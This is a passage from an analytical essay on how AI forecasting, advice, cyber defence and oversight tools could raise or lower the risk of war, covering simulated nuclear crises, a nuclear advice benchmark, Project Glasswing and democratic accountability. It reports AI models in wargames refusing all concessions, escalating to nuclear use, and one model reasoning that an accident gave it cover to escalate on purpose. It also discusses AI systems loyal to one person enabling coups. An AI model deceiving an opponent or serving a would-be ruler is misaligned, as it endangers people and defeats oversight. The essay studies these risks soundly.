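An accurate forecast of a rival's rise can instead lead to war. In the earlier commitment problem, A's growing strength was going to cut B's share from 40 to 20, while fighting at once was worth 30 to B. If B thinks the rise will happen with probability q, waiting is worth 20q + 40(1 − q), or 40 − 20q. B waits as long as q is below one half. A forecast that raises q from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the value of waiting from 34 to 22, and B attacks. In this case, sharing the forecast causes the war, and peace would be safer if only A knew. A forecast that comes early enough at least gives A time to compensate B before the shift.

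States may also respond to better prediction by becoming harder to predict. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* questions whether prediction would leave great powers with fewer secrets, because each could arm in unpredictable ways or find new methods of concealment. A weak state would find this harder. A stronger opponent would know more about it, which might prevent a war of misjudgement but would also make the weak state easier to attack. The essay cites a study by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke in which states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be in disputes with many deaths. This finding gives some support to the hope that better information keeps the peace, although states with satellites differ from others in many other ways.

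Shared forecasts only work if both sides believe them. The essay warns that rival governments might each run a "national" prediction service and cling to conflicting results, much as politicians did with models of the pandemic. Systems that are harder to understand are easier to dismiss as propaganda. Forethought thinks these tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, but worries that whoever can buy the most computing power will get the best forecasts and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

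Someone choosing what to speed up should therefore favour forecasts that both sides can inspect and rerun on public data, especially forecasts of the losses each would suffer in a war. A private system that uses secret intelligence to estimate whether an attack would succeed is much more dangerous, even when its estimates are right.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026 because an intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence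 about the cargo.

American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the affair, aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found the intelligence had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment.

If the account is accurate, people made every decision in this episode, and a person caught the mistake only just in time. The chatbot got a fact wrong, not a forecast, and several people acted on its answer without checking the evidence. A tool that linked each claim in a report to its original source might have prevented this, and would probably be easier to build and test than one that forecasts wars.

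### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The ship is a single case. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how AI models behave in many crises by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation mimicked an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

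| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

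GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without one, counting both sides of the game against itself. It also won six of eight games with a deadline and none of four without one, excluding the game against itself. This is weaker evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Both of its all-out nuclear wars happened because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

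The deadlines may not have caused the change. Payne built them into particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so those games differed from the open-ended ones in more than their time limits. Separating the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

The models' forecasts were fairly accurate until an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A government that relied on such forecasts would learn to trust them in quiet periods, but they might be wrong when a crisis escalated.

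The experiment has a serious weakness as evidence about advisers, because the models were playing leaders who were trying to win. Payne had partly specified the leaders' personalities, and some instructions told the models that an opportunity might not come again. A model in that role may refuse to concede because conceding loses the game, whereas an adviser can recommend a compromise without having to win anything. Payne doesn't propose that AI should make nuclear decisions, and values the games mainly as a way to explore crises, provided researchers check the models against human behaviour.

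The results matter more directly for scenario tools, which use AI models to play foreign governments. If the models never concede, hundreds of simulations will show a rival that never concedes, and a leader may decide that offering a compromise is pointless. The choice of model could also determine the outcome. A game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 ended in seven turns, while one between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although the two games used different scenarios.

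### Asking for advice five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for recommendations. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

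In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE (made by China's Baidu) to 23 per cent for GLM (also Chinese). Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

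GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. If it had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 28 per cent of games of average length (16 turns), but it used them in 64 per cent of Payne's games. A model's role and the pressure it is under seem to matter a great deal, so a reassuring result in one setting is poor evidence about another.

All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since even a model that gave its usual answer 84.5 per cent of the time would give the same answer in all five runs only about that often. More worryingly, on 24 per cent of prompts, and 42 per cent for DeepSeek, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be completely different.

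A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts. Of all the models, it most often recommended no escalation, but it also most often recommended nuclear use.

The country receiving the advice made a large difference. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different policies. In a sample of answers about China, for example, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike changed the results less. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

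A model's advice on escalation also did not reliably predict its advice on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The format may exaggerate this reluctance, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

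The benchmark can't show whether any of this advice was bad, because experts did not answer the same questions. In an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, AI models were more aggressive than national-security experts. Unlike a real adviser, the models in the benchmark had no intelligence reports and could not ask for more information. All the questions were in English, and another study found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese.

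Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, so the escalation rates they found shouldn't be taken as predictions about a model that a government might buy in 2027. Newer models might be steadier or just more persuasive, so a buyer would have to run the tests again.

### An acceptance test for an adviser

Jensen and colleagues recommend several practices for testing models when there is no correct answer. Together, these practices and Payne's results on deadlines suggest a test that a government could run before using a tool in a crisis.

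| Check | How to do it | What should count against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Run identical prompts many times | It recommends both nuclear and non-nuclear action in the same situation |
| Reorder the options | Shuffle them on every run, and allow other answers | Its advice depends on an option's position |
| Swap the countries | Put different states in the same situation, and exchange the two rivals | Its advice changes for reasons that experts reject |
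| Add pressure | Add a deadline or a threat to survival, or change the language | Its advice changes much more than experts' advice does |
| Compare with experts | Give people from several countries the same cases, some of them twice | It is more forceful than nearly all of them, or less consistent |

Five runs are too few to find rare but dangerous advice. If a tool recommends a nuclear threat in one of every 20 runs on average, a tester who does five runs will miss it 77 per cent of the time. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which is a small effort compared with the mistake it might prevent.

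Reordering the options can show whether a model's advice depends on their order. In the two-option arms-control questions, Llama chose whichever option came second about 65 per cent of the time. The order was random, so an adviser that ignored it would have chosen each position about equally often.

The comparison with experts is the most important check, because a tool that always recommended the same reckless action would pass the first two. It is also the hardest to run. Experts disagree sharply about nuclear crises, so the comparison should test whether the tool's advice falls within the range that experienced people would defend, not whether it matches their average answer. Giving the experts some cases more than once shows how consistent they are, which provides a fair standard for the tool.

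A pass would apply only to the version and set-up that the government tested, because new instructions or documents can change a model's behaviour. The test also doesn't measure how people use the advice. Officials could play a crisis exercise with and without the tool, and testers could plant a false claim in one of its reports, like the one about the ship's cargo, to see whether anyone catches it. Even if the tool gives good answers, it has failed if officials who use it catch fewer mistakes than officials who don't.

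### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* on 21 September that negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, both sides announced a channel for AI-related incidents. They also planned an agreement on military crisis communications and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CNN had published its story about the ship two days before the negotiators met, but neither government has linked the story to the talks.

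The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a way to give rapid warnings of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the wider dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release. According to Huxiu, the governments had not settled in September who decides that an incident is a serious threat, or whether each side can set its own threshold for reporting one. This matters for cases like the ship, because an operation that someone cancels at the last minute might never reach the threshold, and the rival would then learn of it only from the press.

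Even with a working channel, the other side might not believe what it was told. If American forces had boarded the ship, Washington could have blamed an AI error, but so could a government that had boarded it on purpose. Some of the models in Payne's games tried to exploit this ambiguity. After an accidental escalation, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that its opponent's ignorance gave it cover to escalate deliberately. A warning would be more believable with evidence, such as records of what the system had produced and who had approved it, though these could expose military secrets.

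In November, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military AI. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but the ban on autonomous AI covers only "major military actions". It is unclear which actions are major, or whether a person who approves a recommendation in ten seconds counts as involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

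The understanding could help prevent a war that a machine starts on its own. It does much less to guard against bad advice, because the planned boarding of the Chinese ship would have complied with it. A rule about AI advice would have to require someone to check the evidence behind an AI-assisted report before forces move. Each government could adopt that rule without waiting for the other.

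## Judging AI for defence against cyber and biological attack

AI can help prevent war by strengthening defences so that attacks fail, as well as by giving better advice to leaders who wrongly think an attack would work. If AI finds and repairs weak software before hackers use it, or detects an engineered disease before it spreads far, an attacker has less to gain. This is probably the most intuitive use of differential technological development. But some defences make war more likely, and in computer security, protecting a system takes largely the same skills as breaking into it.

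### How defence can keep the peace

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used it to explain the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself "decrease the security of others", as *The Security Dilemma Revisited* quotes him. If state A buys tanks for protection, state B has to consider that A could also use them to invade. B then buys tanks too, and the two can slide towards a war that neither wanted. For Jervis, the danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

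| | Rivals can tell the weapons apart | Rivals can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone | States alarm each other, but both can still be fairly secure |
| **Offence has the advantage** | A build-up of offensive weapons gives warning, but attack is tempting | Most dangerous: even peaceful states prepare to attack |

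The balance matters because a split that satisfies both sides exists only if striking first is worth no more than the combined cost of war. In the earlier example, striking first was worth 25 points and the combined cost was 20, so no such split existed. If better defences changed A's chance of winning to 0.6 when it attacks first and 0.5 when it waits, A would want at least 50 points and B at least 40, so they could make a deal.

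However, leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage. In 1914 machine guns and trenches favoured the defender, but the general staffs planned for quick offensives. Unlike forts, repairs to a power company's software are invisible from outside, so cyber defences may be better at defeating attacks than at discouraging them.

A small shift towards defence may not help either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states were best off with a strong defensive advantage, because they needed few weapons to deter each other. They were worst off somewhere in the middle, not where offence was strongest, so moving part of the way from offence to defence could leave both worse off. This result comes from a formal model, not from the history of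 wars, but it is a good reason not to assume that every step towards defence is an improvement.

### Defensive acceleration

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes speeding up defence in many fields at once, from vaccines to computer security. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this defensive acceleration. Unlike Cotton-Barratt's strategy, it also requires that the defences not give more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that when attack is easy, people depend on a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently.

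The criticism that Buterin found most compelling was that powerful AI may be only a few years away, which leaves too little time to build defences unless somebody also slows down the dangerous technology. Buterin suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Power companies and laboratories would have a strong reason to secure their systems. If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would support building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Buterin also admits that militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster and that safety laws usually exempt them, so liability would do little to restrain a government preparing for war.

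Buterin wants tools that work better for protecting things than for destroying them. A missile shield seems to qualify, since it can't destroy a city, but it can still make nuclear war more likely.

### Defences that threaten retaliation

Suppose country B has 100 nuclear warheads and country A has a shield that can stop eight. If B fires them all first, 92 get through and the shield is almost useless. But if A fires first and destroys 90 of B's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop eight of the remaining ten, and only two get through. The shield is most useful to a country that has just attacked. B knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. Two warheads might still be enough to deter A, but B can't be sure of that.

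Software that tracks submarines has the same problem. It protects ships and ports, but it could also find the missile submarines that give a rival its second-strike capability.

The label "defensive" is a less useful test of a tool than whether it protects each side's ability to retaliate and communicate, or one side's ability to attack without facing retaliation. The answer can depend on where a country puts the tool. Interceptors around missile silos help a country retaliate after an attack, while the same interceptors around its cities could protect it from retaliation.

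### Nuclear command and early-warning computers

If B suspects that A's hackers could cut its leaders off from their missiles, it may let local commanders fire without orders, or plan to launch as soon as its radar shows an attack. Either makes accidental war more likely. So A is safer when B's command computers are secure, even though A's generals might like to be able to disable them. Using AI to secure these computers on both sides passes the test more clearly than any other use of AI for defence.

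The two sides would struggle to do this together, because B wouldn't let an American model read its launch software and A wouldn't want to reveal what its own hackers know. Each side could instead scan its own systems with a model it controls, and both could promise to stay out of the other's nuclear networks. Neither could fully verify that promise, but both have a reason to keep it, because spies who break into a command network to listen look much like attackers preparing to shut it down.

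Repairs can also cause failures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the classified internal network of the US National Security Agency went down in November 2026 during what the agency called routine maintenance. If an early-warning system went down like this in a crisis, the outage could look like the start of an attack. Operators should therefore test each repair on a copy, keep a second system running unchanged in the meantime, and avoid updates when tensions are high.

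### Power, water and banks

Securing civilian infrastructure mainly removes an easy way to hurt or blackmail a country, and makes it harder to cause chaos at the start of a war. It doesn't affect anyone's nuclear weapons. A country with a very secure power grid might feel freer to attack a rival's, but the rival could still retaliate in other ways.

Secure and reliable systems also give leaders fewer chances to mistake an accident for an attack. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed, two large American banks had outages, the NSA lost its network, and US aviation authorities halted flights across the country for more than four hours. Lichtenberg reports that no company or agency called any of the failures an attack, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there was no evidence that they were connected. The United States wasn't in a military crisis, but the same failures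 could have been much more dangerous during, for example, a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Disease detection as a deterrent

An attacker gains little from releasing a disease that the target can detect and contain. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) build a US strategy on this idea, covering detection, attribution (finding out who was responsible), rapid response and recovery. Such a strategy matters more now because, as they note, biological capabilities that once required a state programme are increasingly available to others.

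Early detection helps a great deal because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner leaves doctors with one thirty-second as many cases (2^5 = 32). AI could help by searching sewage samples and hospital records for unusual patterns. The response also has to reduce the spread. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner indoor air halves that number, and 60 per cent of infected people stay at home before they infect anyone, the average falls to 0.6 (3 × 0.5 × 0.4) and the outbreak dies out.

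These tools pass the test if many countries have them, but a secret vaccine does not. One reason not to use a contagious weapon is that it may spread back to the attacker's own people, and secretly vaccinating them would remove that reason. Surveillance data and vaccine designs are therefore safer when governments share them. Sharing also makes it easier to show that a natural outbreak wasn't a rival's attack.

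The evidence that such systems deter anyone is thin, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. These systems would do less against a poison or a disease that doesn't spread between people, and might not discourage a terrorist who only wants to cause panic. But they would be useful against natural epidemics even if they deterred nobody, and unlike a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, they don't require access to a rival's laboratories.

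### Deciding who gets cyber skills first

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get people to install it. AI helps with all of these steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report growing evidence that groups linked to governments use AI in their cyber operations. A developer can't easily make a model that only defenders could use, but it can give defenders access first.

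This is called differential access. A 2025 framework by policy researchers describes three versions of it, from least to most restrictive.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk skills | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Funding start-ups that protect power grids |
| Manage access | Medium-risk skills | Users the developer has vetted and monitors | Letting security researchers write exploits to test software |
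| Deny by default | The highest-risk skills | A few trusted defenders | A government runs the model and tests other organisations' systems for them |

The developer first assesses what the model can do, then asks which defenders matter most and whether they could use it safely. A small water company may be important but have nobody who could run such a model, so it may be better to help the firm that supplies its software. The framework also treats restrictions as temporary, because attackers can use slightly less capable open models, steal the restricted one or build their own. If a developer denies a model to everyone, defenders will be unprepared when attackers get something similar.

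### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The first major trial of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release, so it gave access to about 50 organisations to help them secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as differential access. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

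On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Trusted users could get Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards.

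Fortune (2026) reported that the US government soon barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, because it feared that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic then shut both models off worldwide. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. The rule was meant to keep Mythos from attackers, but the shutdown also interrupted companies that were using it defensively to find flaws in their own systems.

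Selected defenders had nine weeks between the first announcement and the release of Fable 5, less than the 90 days software makers normally get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Their real head start was longer because safeguards kept the most dangerous skills from the public, but it depended on those safeguards working and on other companies taking longer to catch up.

### How large the leap was

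In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

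It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI rates Mythos more highly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

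This is a slightly worrying result for a programme meant to help defenders. The clearest improvement was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Exploits help defenders confirm that a flaw is real, but defenders then have to fix it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious in these projects, and found about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. But few of the flaws had been through every step from discovery to repair.

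| Open-source flaws | Possible flaws found | Reported to the people who maintain the code | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September 2026 | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 202 or 421 |

The May figures for reports and fixes come from a public dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who works for a company that sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 fixes while its dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile them. Even 421 is only about 17 per cent of the flaws reported. Garrity also found that the model overrated the danger. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

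In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was early and that some fixes had gone uncounted. By September, the argument that it was early was much weaker. The main cause of the slow repairs is a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, using a weaker, public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

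Fixing only some of a system's flaws protects it less than it seems to. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding and using each one. The attacker is almost certain to get in. If defenders fix 80 of the flaws, the attacker still has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20), and if they fix 95, the chance is 23 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the last 20 repairs. Until those are made, it helps to have protections that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or dividing a network so that one break-in doesn't open all of it.

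So far there is no sign that attackers have gained in proportion to the number of flaws. Lichtenberg reports that the public count of new flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025, but that the number needing urgent repair had hardly grown. Attackers have become faster, though. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

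Defenders who rush security updates may break their own systems. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive blamed recent failures on security updates made in response to AI. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that other banks and the NSA had told Congress the same. But *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) rates that report unproven, because it relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations. Rushed patches probably caused some of the failures, but not all of them. Microsoft, for instance, traced its outage to a bug in a July update.

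Therefore, someone who wants to help defenders should probably spend less on finding flaws, which companies already pay for, and more on AI that writes and tests patches and helps volunteers install them safely.

### One country's advantage and its rival's fears

Project Glasswing gave most of its early help to American companies, and Claude is officially unavailable in China. This could lower the risk of war. If American power grids and banks are harder to attack, China has less reason to attack them in a crisis, and American leaders have less reason to panic when something fails. China also uses much of the same open-source software, so a patch to Linux protects servers in both countries.

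A model that finds flaws in American code can also find them in Chinese code. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials see Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resent being refused access even for ordinary use. The delay in fixing flaws makes their fear more reasonable. In September, Anthropic had a list of more than 23,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could fix them. Many were probably minor or false, but Chinese officials can't check which ones are real or whether American intelligence agencies have seen the list. The June order had also shown that the US government could decide who used the model.

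The reported Chinese response was fairly mild. Officials were drafting sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first, and nothing suggests that they considered using force. The account relies on anonymous sources and covers only a few months of a competition that may last for years. The danger would be much greater if China came to believe that such a model could disable its nuclear command.

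An advantage for one country's defenders seems likely to lower the risk of war if the benefits reach its rival quickly, and to raise it if the advantage is mostly secret knowledge about how to break in. Giving China the model would also give it the ability to write exploits, which the United States is very unlikely to accept. Sharing repairs is much easier. Anthropic could reduce its list of unreported flaws by paying more people to check them, and could publish the patches. Chinese engineers can read a patch to open-source code before installing it, so they don't have to trust the company that wrote it.

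## Judging AI that helps citizens and legislatures check their leaders

Better defences, inspections and advice help a government that wants to avoid a needless war. They do much less to restrain a leader who gains from a war while others bear the harm, because such a leader may attack even when well informed and offered a fair settlement. Of Cotton-Barratt's three favourite kinds of tool, only those for democratic accountability directly address this cause of war.

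### When war pays the leader but not the country

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's "political bias" as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A bias of 1 means the leader weighs war as the whole country would. A dictator who keeps most of the plunder has a bias above 1, and so does a president who expects to win the next election because of a war. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

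Suppose countries A and B each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, a country gains 0.5 × 40 = 20 and loses 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so war leaves it 10 worse off. A leader with bias b multiplies the gains by b and wants to attack if 20b is more than 30, that is, if b is above 1.5.

B can sometimes pay A not to attack. An unbiased leader of B would pay up to 10, the average cost of the war to B. If A's leader has a bias of 2, war is worth 2 × 20 − 30 = 10 to them, and each point B pays counts double, so a payment of 5 is enough. A bias of 3 requires the full 10. Above 3, A's leader wants more than B will pay, so they fight. If both leaders have a bias above 1.5, both want war and no payment can prevent it. Inspectors and treaty arbiters would not help in this example, because neither side is hiding anything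 and A would keep its promise once paid.

### Whether accountable leaders fight less

If elections restrain leaders, we should expect those who can't run again to fight more. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) used data from 1816 to 2001 to estimate the yearly chance of a militarised dispute between two countries. Such disputes include threats and minor clashes as well as wars.

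| Pair of countries | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first term | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader who can't be re-elected | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

The third row is the most informative. These countries have elections and probably share many values, but at least one leader can't be re-elected, and they clash about as often as autocracies do. Another possible explanation comes from a study by Haynes, cited by Conconi and colleagues, in which rivals were more likely to resist threats from presidents in their last term because they doubted the presidents' resolve. However, a study of 48 democracies by Zeigler and others found that leaders who couldn't be re-elected started more conflicts themselves.

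Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for the peace between democracies if democracy itself had no effect. They found that it would have to be far stronger than the causes proposed by scholars who think democracy plays no part. This is good evidence that democracy matters, but it doesn't show that democracies stay at peace with each other because their leaders fear losing office.

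The last row shows that a democracy and an autocracy are no less likely to clash than two autocracies. Accountability on one side doesn't seem to be enough to lower the risk, which is discouraging for anyone worried about the United States and China.

### How AI could free leaders from other people

A leader's bias depends partly on who can punish a bad decision. Suppose a ruler would get 2 per cent of the gains from a war and suffer 2 per cent of the losses, with the losses coming mainly from the risk that angry generals and officials might rebel. If the ruler no longer needs them and the share of the losses falls to 1 per cent, the bias (the share of gains divided by the share of losses) rises from 1 to 2, which is enough to make the ruler want war in the example.

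Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers a dictator still relies on. This would be most dangerous in the military. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how citizens could lose influence more slowly, without a coup. If ordinary people contribute less to the economy and pay a smaller share of taxes, a state loses less by ignoring them, even if it still holds elections.

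Autonomous weapons may also make fighting politically easier. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that a strong country will find it easier to invade a weak one if few of its own soldiers die. If robots cut the attacker's losses from 10 to 4, its leader wants war at any bias above 1.2, instead of 1.5. Fewer deaths in each war is a benefit, but more wars could outweigh it.

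An oversight tool works by giving legislatures, courts and voters better information, so it has to arrive while they still have power over the leader. It can't replace the check provided by soldiers who would have refused an order.

### An auditor for public claims

In Forethought's design, an oversight body, such as a parliamentary committee, obtains an institution's internal records to check whether they match the institution's public statements. AI indexes the institution's speeches, press releases and budgets and compares each claim with the records. It looks for claims that the records don't support and for decisions that broke normal procedure. Where something seems wrong, it investigates further and rates how serious the problem is. People review the serious cases. The system reports its findings without releasing the documents behind them, much as a confidential arms auditor would.

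In the modest version, existing auditors use AI to read records they can already demand. Forethought thinks current AI can do the core of this work fairly reliably, and mistakes matter less because people check the important findings. An American inspector general, who investigates a government agency from within, could start with documents that the agency refuses to publish. The AI would assess whether the legal grounds for secrecy apply, and the documents would stay on the inspector's computers.

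In the ambitious version, monitoring is continuous: institutions would regularly deposit their records in a secure system that no person could browse, and AI would flag contradictions as they appeared. This could expose a false claim before a vote instead of years later, but it would probably need new laws and much greater reliability. If the system checked 10,000 statements a year and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it would make 100 false accusations. Forethought suggests letting the accused institution reply by giving the system more evidence.

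### Checking the case for war in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a secret National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement of Iraq's weapons. The CIA published a version of it a week before Congress was due to vote on using force. Such estimates often take months, but the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the agencies compiled both versions within weeks.

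After the war, Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two documents by hand. The secret one read, "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" (biological weapons). The public one dropped "We judge", which presented an opinion as fact, and made similar changes to four other key findings. It also left out the agencies' confidence levels and the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau. An impartial tool would also report the cuts that made Iraq look less dangerous, such as a deleted remark that Iraq had added much of its chemical weapons stockpile in the last year.

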